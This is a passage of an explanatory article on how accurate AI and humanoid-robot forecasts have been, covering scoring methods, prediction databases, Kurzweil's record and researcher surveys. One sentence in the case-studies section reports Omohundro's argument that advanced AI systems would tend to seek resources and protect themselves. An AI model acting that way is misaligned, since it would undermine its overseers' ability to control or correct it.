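# Public and expert forecasts of artificial intelligence and humanoid robots: their track record, and whether people predict what they want

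## How forecasts are scored and how a preference could bend them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) and humanoid robots are claims about when, or whether, machines will reach some ability or come into some use. Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when machines will be as capable as people. Engineers and companies have also long predicted dates for humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and meant to work in places, and with tools, made for people. The AI forecasts mostly concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is roughly AI that can do most or all human tasks or jobs as well as people, though each survey words the definition differently. A forecast of the arrival date is called a timeline, and the date is usually the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

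Many of those dates have now passed, so we can check how accurate the forecasts were. People also hope for these machines or dread them, sometimes strongly, and those feelings may influence the dates they predict. But a forecast is not necessarily wrong if its date passes without the event, and an enthusiast may name an early year for reasons other than hope.

### What makes a forecast right or wrong

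The simplest forecast is a point date, such as "human-level AI in 2030". It is hard to check because the speaker rarely explains what the date means. It could be the most likely year, the year by which the speaker thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, or a year by which the speaker is almost certain it will have happened. If the speaker means the 50% year, the event should come later about half the time, so a reader learns very little from one miss. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. He found that the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, and that the information needed to check even a precise one can be hard to find.

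A probability by a date ("a 30% chance by 2030") removes some of this ambiguity, but it still needs a defined event and a rule for deciding whether the event happened by then. That decision is called the forecast's resolution. A full distribution gives a probability for every year, with some share left over for "never", so it covers any deadline. Few people have such a distribution in mind, so survey researchers usually ask for two or three points and fit a curve through them. Surveys of AI researchers have shown that the wording of the question alone can change the answers, which is known as a framing effect.

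Resolution is the most troublesome part of scoring AI forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda for the field, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) held that people must be able to evaluate a forecast's target objectively and without ambiguity. Chess met that standard. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. HLMI has no rating to plot, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues count it among the "abstract, poorly defined notions" that make timelines less useful.

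One remedy for loosely worded predictions is to have judges decide whether they came true. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organization, described how Richard Albright had a panel of eight experts rate 100 technology predictions from *The Year 2000*, a book by the futurologist Herman Kahn and a co-author. But judges cannot supply the probability that a prediction's author left out, and without it nobody can tell a bold forecast from a cautious one.

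### The Brier score and calibration

For forecasts that do carry a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score. Write *p* for the stated probability, and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* forecasts,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For example, two people might forecast the same ten events, one giving each event a 90% chance and the other giving each 50%. The second person scores (0.5)² = 0.25 on every event, whether or not it happens.

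| Events that happen, out of ten | Score of the person who says 90% | Score of the person who says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the confident forecaster leaned the right way on seven events out of ten but scored no better than someone who said 50% every time. The score was (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25, because the three misses added 0.81 each and cancelled out the gains from the seven hits. If the forecaster had said 70% every time, the score would have improved to 0.21.

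The formula is meant to reward honest forecasts. If a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on the announcement, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so announcing more or less confidence than they have worsens their expected score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the score at the US Weather Bureau for this reason. He wrote that, under this score, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself", whereas under other schemes forecasters had learned to hedge or to study the scheme instead of the weather.

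His original version adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, and a person who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.095 and 0.21 on today's scale). A forecaster shows skill by scoring below 0.42, which anyone could get by knowing only how often it rains. Forecasters of HLMI have no such baseline, because nobody has a record of how often such things arrive.

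Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a person gives an 80% chance, about 80% should occur. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained more often when the stated chance was higher, but it rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. Such forecasters can tell wet days from dry ones but need to lower their high probabilities. Conversely, a forecaster who always gives the long-run average chance of rain can be perfectly calibrated but no help to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

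An illustration by Kolassa has both features in one small table. It contains 64 predictions, of which 30 came true.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 88% |

The forecasts in the middle of the table are close to ideal. The errors are at the ends, where two "impossible" events happened and one "certain" event did not. The Brier score is 0.199. Giving each of the 64 events a 47% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.249.

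Both measures need many separate events. If a thousand people predict that human-level AI will arrive by a certain year, they will all be right or all be wrong, because their forecasts depend on a single outcome. Many failed predictions on one subject are therefore weaker evidence about forecasters than the same number of failed predictions about separate events.

### Checking a long-range forecast early

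Gruetzemacher and colleagues class forecasts more than five years ahead as long-term, which includes most HLMI timelines. One way to check these forecasts is to wait for the target year, but two other methods can partly check them sooner.

One method uses milestones. A person who expects HLMI in 2050 often also predicts when a machine will write a working program or fold laundry, and those predictions can be checked sooner. If the milestones keep arriving years earlier than the person predicted, the 2050 date deserves less trust too, though how much less is uncertain. The research agenda came out of a Delphi study, an anonymous expert survey that shares the group's answers between rounds. Participants rated the validation of AI forecasts the most important question on their list, at 4.62 out of 5, with eight people answering that item. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether near-term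 progress can validate a long-range forecast at all. A forecaster may understand the next two years of engineering well without having any special insight into the following thirty.

The other shortcut uses the probability that a forecaster gave to dates now past. Suppose that in 2016 Ann gave some machine ability a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2060, while Ben gave it 60% by 2025. If 2025 ends without it, Ann's 2025 forecast scores 0.01 and Ben's scores 0.36. Ann had thought this outcome 90% likely and Ben 40%, so it favours her view over his by a factor of 2.25. That is modest evidence, and it is almost no evidence about her 2060 forecast. If Ann is consistent, she should now put the chance by 2060 at 44%, which is the 40 points she had given to 2026 through 2060 divided by the 90 points she had given to the ability arriving after 2025 or never.

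In every tally of old predictions, only the people who expected an event early can turn out wrong before it happens. Those who said "in a hundred years" or "never" can't be proved wrong until it arrives, and then they are all proved wrong at once. A count taken before then makes forecasters as a group look too hasty, even if their dates were sensibly spread around the true one. Milestones that arrive ahead of schedule are the main corrective, since they reveal which forecasts were too late.

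### Motivated reasoning and desirability bias

Wishful thinking is an obvious explanation when forecasts consistently miss in one direction. A more exact term from psychology is motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in ways that favour the conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, separated the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, and argued that both affect reasoning by changing which memories and rules of thumb a person calls up. For example, someone who wants to believe they have an academic future remembers good marks more readily than bad ones. People believe they are searching fairly, which Kunda described with a borrowed phrase, the "illusion of objectivity". But they reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Motivation can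 also affect when people stop searching. In the experiment reported in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, participants stopped gathering evidence sooner when they thought the answer was the one they wanted.

Desirability bias means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one does not. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, treat it as a special case of motivated reasoning and give a reason to expect it to be weaker than the general kind. Predictions, unlike beliefs about one's own charm, can be proven wrong, so predictors may fear looking foolish or being disappointed. Some will lower their expectations to protect themselves. A forecast for 2060 puts its author under very little of this pressure, so wishes should influence long-range technology forecasts more than a bet on Saturday's match. This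 is an inference from the theory and still needs testing.

Krizan and Windschitl also insist on distinguishing the bias from overoptimism, which can have causes other than hope. A person may underestimate the risk of a disease because nobody told them what causes it. Similarly, roboticists may promise a product too early because they have never run a factory.

### Why people might expect what they like

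It is well established that people tend to expect what they like. Krizan and Windschitl recount that before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted a Roosevelt win and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted a Hoover win. In later US presidential races, the correlation between voting intention and predicted winner ranged from .42 to .68. The cause of this link is much harder to establish, and desirability bias is only one of several possible explanations.

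A forecast may instead shape a preference. Voters sometimes come to favor the candidate they think will win (the bandwagon effect), and a person who has concluded that capable robots are inevitable may start to accept them and see their advantages.

A third factor may lead people both to want a technology and to expect it. The obvious candidate is knowledge. Someone who uses an AI system every day and finds it good has reason to welcome the next one and to expect it soon. General optimism would have the same effect, and so would coverage in a newspaper the person trusts.

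People who find AI exciting and expect it soon are more likely to make a career of it, so a survey of specialists will include many respondents who are both enthusiastic and expect AI early, even if no one's enthusiasm altered a forecast. Who agrees to take part can also affect the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to their Delphi study and 15 took part, and the organizers suspected that these volunteers differed from the rest.

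People may also give forecasts that serve their interests. A founder raising money for a robot company has reason to name an early year in public, whatever they privately expect. Krizan and Windschitl report that in 1954 the psychologist Julian Rotter raised a version of this objection to the early laboratory work. His objection was that a prize might make people more willing to say they expect to win without making them expect it. A false statement misleads investors as much as a sincere mistake does, but it isn't evidence of how the speaker reasons.

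Finally, some forecasters can affect the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win trains harder and so is more likely to win. Similarly, a chief executive who sets a delivery target for humanoid robots can influence whether it is met, so it is partly reasonable for that person's expectations to be linked to what they want. Krizan and Windschitl left such cases out of their review.

### What would show a bias

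A correlation between liking an outcome and expecting it fits all of these accounts, so it cannot distinguish between them. Controlling statistically for what people already believed helps somewhat. If the correlation then disappears, it gives no positive evidence of motivated reasoning, because someone who cared only about accuracy could show the same pattern. *Reasoning about climate change* makes this argument about political identity. But the disappearance does not rule out motivated reasoning either. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people usually want and believe the same things, and that a prior belief may itself come from an earlier wish.

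The cleanest solution is to assign the preference at random. For example, an experimenter can show everyone the same deck of cards, then pay a randomly chosen half of the participants if a picture card comes up and charge the other half if it does. Neither temperament nor knowledge can then explain a difference between the groups. Rotter's worry still applies, and researchers have tried to address it by paying participants for accurate predictions. Findings from such experiments are mixed enough that Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) called the direct effect of preference on belief a matter of some controversy, although *Not by desire alone* holds that later experiments have eased the doubts.

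Researchers can't randomly assign people a lifelong attitude to AI, but they can vary what participants read about its consequences, or find people whose wishes and expectations already differ. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) did the second in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, with 900 people before the 2016 US presidential election. They asked each person who they wanted to win and who they thought would win, presented evidence for one side, and asked again. People changed their beliefs more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it fitted what they had believed.

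Outside the laboratory, the strongest sign that preferences bend forecasts is that people with opposite wishes err in opposite directions. Suppose enthusiasts gave a set of robot milestones an average chance of 60%, opponents gave the same milestones 20%, and 40% of them happened. Each group would have erred towards what it wanted. If instead the enthusiasts had said 60%, the opponents 50%, and only 20% of the milestones had happened, both groups would have been too high, and their opposite wishes could not explain most of the error, which they shared. Even the first pattern is not proof, since the two groups may have read different things. But it is much stronger evidence than a gap between two sets of forecasts that nobody has yet checked against outcomes, because one group may be right.

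Testing for desirability bias requires knowing which answer a forecaster hopes for, and with AI that is easy to get wrong. An early date is the hopeful answer only for someone who welcomes the technology. If someone expects AI to take their job, or to do something worse, desirability bias would push their forecast later. An alarmed forecaster who names an early year is therefore going against the bias, but may have another motive, because a near date makes a warning harder to ignore. Many people want the medical advances and fear the unemployment, so for them neither direction is clearly wishful. Researchers have to ask respondents both what they want and what they predict, for the same event and date.

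## Collected predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

Several founders of AI published predictions of when human-level machines would arrive. Researchers have since collected such predictions into databases, so we can check how accurate they were and whether they follow a pattern. The databases do not record what the forecasters wanted, and nobody surveyed the founders about their hopes. One research team tried to study this indirectly by comparing forecasters' predicted dates with their ages.

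### Forecasts from the first two decades

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote a proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, the meeting that gave AI its name. They wanted ten men to spend two months working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in one summer. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged that all of these tasks had proved much harder than the proposal claimed and that nobody had completed them by 2014. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than the organisers had thought.

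Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, made more exact predictions. In a 1957 talk he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1960 he made his best-known forecast, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts, found that the surrounding passage is less sweeping. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that depend on face-to-face contact, so he may not have had HLMI in mind. The forecast was still wrong, because machines in 1980 could do only a small part of human work.

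Minsky, then 33, wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he was more confident, writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Even allowing thirty years for a generation, that deadline passed in 1997.

The most startling forecast attributed to Minsky comes from a 1970 *Life* article, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also made other mistakes in the article. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Muehlhauser thinks there are many reasons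 to doubt the article, though it remains one of the most cited examples of early hype.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave several dates, and his forecast moved later over time. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978, 16 years away. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten years. Both 1978 and the full range from 1984 to 2004 have passed.

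People repeat these forecasts largely because they failed, so they are a poor guide to how accurate forecasters were in general. We would also need the forgotten predictions to judge that.

### The 2012 study of 95 timelines

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, made the first serious attempt to count these predictions. They used 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the nonprofit Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI with roughly human mental abilities.

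The two researchers expected the timelines to be poor before they looked at them. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive is forecasting something that has never happened, and will usually get no feedback.

The 95 predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year by hand. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and if a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a survey, he used the median expert's answer, so dozens of people counted as one prediction. If a forecaster gave a date for only partial AI, or for AI far beyond human ability, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it.

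Some of these choices matter. Armstrong had to decide, for example, whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later revision of the same data by AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival and effects of human-level AI, gives a more extreme example. If one person predicts AI "in about 100 years" and another "within about 100 years", they probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule can put their predictions fifty years apart.

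Armstrong and Sotala reported that the predicted dates varied widely. Predictions were often fifty years apart, and seven fell after 2100. Even without those seven, the standard deviation was 26 years. At most a few of these forecasters could be close to the truth.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%) put AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. This cluster fits an old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A cynical explanation is that a date twenty years off is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong before the forecaster's career ends. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster among experts "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates.

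They also saw no sign that expertise improved the predictions, because the graphs for experts and non-experts looked almost identical. They suspected that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as earlier ones, because 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A forecast made in 1965 could only have failed by 2012 if it named a date less than 47 years ahead, so the failed group could not contain any long forecasts from that period. The many short forecasts in that group are therefore unsurprising, and 15 cases are too few for the shape of a graph to mean much.

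### The spreadsheet error

The conclusion about experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether each person was an expert. It has a column for how they arrived at the prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" (reasoning from similar past cases) and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had counted 62 predictions as expert, and exactly 62 carry the label "expert authority". Sotala thought they must have mistaken that label for a record of who was an expert, and both men accepted the correction.

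The "expert" label covers experts who offered an intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computing power was therefore classed as a non-expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good, appear in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Grace found only about ten of the 95 entries obviously misplaced, so the label does track expertise to some extent, but she did not think the match was close enough to support a conclusion about experts.

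AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters into four groups: researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. Armstrong compared the dates that each group gave.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
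| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists expected human-level AI soon, while people outside both AI and futurism mostly did not. In AI Impacts' revised data, the median date for predictions made since 2000 was 2033 among 13 AGI researchers, 2051 among 16 other AI researchers, and 2101 among six people outside both AI and futurism. These differences don't show that AGI researchers are more accurate, and they may partly reflect who chooses to work on AGI.

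The correction does not affect the finding that forecasters disagree widely, which never depended on the faulty column. It weakens the evidence for a cluster. Armstrong still saw a tendency to name dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others", but that window is 50% wider than the original one, and he described the data as "incredibly sparse". The corrected data no longer support the claim that expert and non-expert predictions are indistinguishable. That claim had already spread before the correction, and the 2014 paper by Armstrong and his colleagues repeats it as an established result.

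### How much the database can show

AI Impacts cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, bringing the total to 65. The median year under Armstrong's coding stayed at 2030. AI Impacts also coded the predictions its own way, recording one date before which the forecaster thought AI less likely than not and another after which the forecaster thought it more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037, so the typical date does not depend much on who does the coding.

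People made most of the predictions within twenty years of one another, so we can't learn much from them about whether forecasters keep pushing the date back. The correlation between when people made a prediction and how far off they placed human-level AI was only 0.13. But the six earliest predictions, all from before 1980, each placed it less than 30 years away, the overall median. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would fall below it with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

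The 65 forecasts are not a representative sample either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three sources: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the data worked for an institute with ties to that circle of futurists, and they may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. They found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser interprets the histories as showing that by the mid-1970s AI researchers had become wary of giving such dates. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area.

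### Do people date AI within their own lifetime?

The database allowed one direct test of whether wishes shape predictions. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which he named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict an exciting technology will arrive in the last years of their own lives. With AI, the motive would be strong, because some enthusiasts expect advanced AI to save them from death. A forecaster who wants that badly enough would predict that it will arrive just early enough to benefit them.

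Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, they calculated the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, the gaps should cluster around zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero, and the researchers rejected the law.

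A second check on the revised data supports the same conclusion. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive the year they reached that age, a 30-year-old would say fifty years and a 60-year-old would say twenty, so age and predicted time to AI would have a correlation of −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −.017, which is practically zero. Summarizing its work on the subject, AI Impacts (2015) concluded that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI.

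This is good evidence against the Maes-Garreau law, which says that forecasters predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives. It is much weaker evidence against wishful prediction in general, because someone who wants to live to see AI would be satisfied with any date before their death and would prefer an earlier one. If a 40-year-old who expects to live to 85 predicts AI in twenty years, the prediction counts against the law because it falls 25 years before the expected death, but the forecaster still expects to see AI. If every forecaster said "twenty years" regardless of age, there would be no correlation with age, and nearly everyone under 60 would still expect to live to see AI.

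If the gaps were spread evenly over sixty years, 17% of them would fall within a given ten-year window by chance, compared with the 22% observed. With only 55 predictions, that difference is compatible with no effect, and also with a few people doing what Kelly described.

A more basic problem is that the researchers used age as a proxy for a wish that nobody measured. Some forecasters may have dreaded AI, or never thought of being rescued by it. Others may have expected medicine to extend their lives well beyond their actuarial life expectancy, in which case the researchers' estimate of when they would die would be the wrong date to compare with their predictions.

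### Case studies of famous predictions

We can learn little about why a forecast went wrong by counting predicted dates. In a 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues assessed how five well-known predictions would have looked to a careful reader at the time and how they had held up since.

The 2014 team's assessment of the Dartmouth proposal was surprisingly favorable. The team thought the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, and that its main fault at the time was a lack of qualifiers. Its authors had built computers or worked on the theory behind them, had broken the problem into parts, and knew about many of the obstacles. They were used to getting results by making simple models of hard problems. Computers could already do long calculations that people found very difficult, so they naturally but wrongly assumed that computers would soon manage things people found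 easy, such as understanding a sentence.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. He had noticed that early successes in AI repeatedly led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He argued that programs of the kind then in use would struggle with ambiguous language, context, and the unconscious part of recognising an object. Armstrong and colleagues found that he was often right, and for the right reasons. But he also said that "the boundary may be near" for what computers could do, and that in the long run intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess and produce understandable translations.

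The 2014 team thought it would have been very hard in 1965 to know to trust Dreyfus over the AI researchers, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts in an insulting tone. Muehlhauser is more hopeful. He found the arguments in Dreyfus's report clear and noticed that the few replies from AI researchers often misrepresented them. He guesses that someone who had spent more than forty hours studying the field would have sided with the sceptics, though he admits that he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next fifty years went.

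The optimists predicted too much success, and Dreyfus, who ridiculed the field, predicted too much failure. Desirability bias would produce these opposite errors, but two cases chosen for their fame can't establish that it did. Dreyfus's philosophical views would also have led him to the same conclusion whether or not he disliked AI.

Two of the other cases were not really forecasts. The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" is a thought experiment about whether a program can understand anything, and Searle said it put no limit on what machines could do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from his 1980 paper. They counted two as correct, including one that AI based on manipulating symbols would not succeed, and left one open. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, whatever their goals. Armstrong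 and colleagues thought this was more useful as a warning of what could happen than as a prediction. In both cases, the verdict depends heavily on how the judges worded the prediction.

### Scoring Ray Kurzweil

The fifth case was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the most enthusiastic forecasters of AI. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists many predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. Few other forecasters have made so many predictions for specific years that we can now check.

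Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them. Each volunteer rated as many statements as they could, in a random order. One person rated all 172, and together they made 531 ratings. A statement counted as true if it had happened by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years. Armstrong later organised a similar exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

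| Rating | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The volunteers rated 42% of the ten-year predictions true or weakly true, but only 24% of the twenty-year ones. Many of the failed predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected ordinary phone calls to include three-dimensional images, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available.

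Whether 42% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were, and nobody has a baseline for that. The 2014 team found the result impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil*, the online report of the first exercise, raised several objections. Many statements tend to be right or wrong together because they all assume that computers keep getting faster. Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can also add an easy correct answer. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional, and one volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities, so his predictions can't be given a Brier score.

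The result can also vary widely depending on who rates the predictions. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through a site called Youtopia, rated only 30% of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Their ratings deserve less weight because they were neither blinded nor done in random order. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also discussed the difficulty of scoring him.

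Kurzweil scored himself far higher, claiming 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94%) in one review and 127 out of 147 (86%) in another. The totals differ because he divided the text differently, so the comparison with 42% is not exact, but counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Kurzweil knew what he had meant and could read a vague sentence in the way that made it true, as one would expect from motivated reasoning. This is evidence about how he judged his forecasts afterwards, not about whether hope influenced the dates he gave in 1999.

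### Publication bias and the forecasters nobody quoted

Every forecast discussed so far is one that somebody chose to make public, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to think that early dates are published more often than late ones. People like to state views that others don't hold. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more cause for concern, and so more to say, than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer more alarming books. People also ask specialists for their opinions, and specialists may lean towards optimism to begin with.

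The way researchers collect predictions can make this worse. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. (In the test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.) The original database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't look like a date for AI. The database also contained several predictions of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Only the "within 70 years" answers were included.

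AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias by comparing seven surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people. Surveys should be less affected by it because respondents usually agree to take part before they see the question, and they answer it whether or not they have something exciting to say. The survey medians were later than the statements by 7, 11 and 23 years in three cases, within the statements' range in three, and two years earlier in one. AI Impacts put the overall difference at about a decade or a little less. This estimate is rough because the groups were small and did not match well. A difference of that size is too small to explain forecasts that missed by thirty or forty years.

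The most useful check on the early pundits is a 1972 poll reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence said when they expected computers to have the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years.

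Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer in Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists was fifty years, or 2022. Almost all later surveys have had medians of thirty to forty years, so Michie's respondents were, if anything, more cautious than their successors. Sixty-three people answered the question, whereas the MIRI data contain only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so the period's famous quotations represent a small and unusually optimistic minority.

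AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* found little information about how the poll was done and could not tell whether Michie had run it himself. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone whose estimate was 35 years might have rounded up to 50, and apparently nobody asked how confident they were. By 1972 the field had already had some hard disappointments, and the US government had stopped funding machine translation. The poll therefore shows that most computer scientists did not share Minsky's views by then, but not that they had doubted Simon in 1960.

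There are only scattered signs of doubt from those earlier years. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, said at a 1961 meeting that computers and brains worked in very different ways and that some problems might need a new type of machine. At the same meeting, Minsky bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long that would take and whether he would live to see it. Muehlhauser suspects that many other researchers had doubts but saw no reason to publish them.

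Researchers could also have reasons to make AI sound distant. Michie and McCarthy were among ten researchers who met in Italy in 1972 to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Powell (2023) argues that participants who said it was too early to speculate about those effects were being disingenuous and were thinking of threats to their funding. Powell does not apply this argument to the dates in the poll, but it suggests that cautious public statements from that period may have been self-interested.

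When Grace wrote in 2015, almost three quarters of the answers in Michie's poll could still have turned out right. The 50-year mark passed in 2022 without a computer that matched an adult human across the board, so the 59% who chose 50 years or less were too early. They include the 27% who chose 20 years or less, whose dates had passed by 1992. The other 42% of respondents set no upper limit, so their answers are still open.

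## Surveys of AI researchers checked against later events

Surveys, unlike collections of published predictions, include researchers who would never have published a date. Since 2012, research teams have run six sizeable surveys asking AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Respondents as a group gave it a 50% chance of arriving by dates between 2040 and 2061, so we can't check those forecasts yet. But many of the dates they gave for smaller milestones have passed.

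### Who answered and what they expected

Earlier polls were mostly small, and their results depended heavily on who took part. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than fifty years and 41% said never.

Müller and Bostrom published those answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), alongside a larger survey of their own. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field, of whom 29 replied. The AGI group gave a median date of 2040, the philosophy group 2048, and the other two groups 2050. The overall median was 2040, largely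 because the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies.

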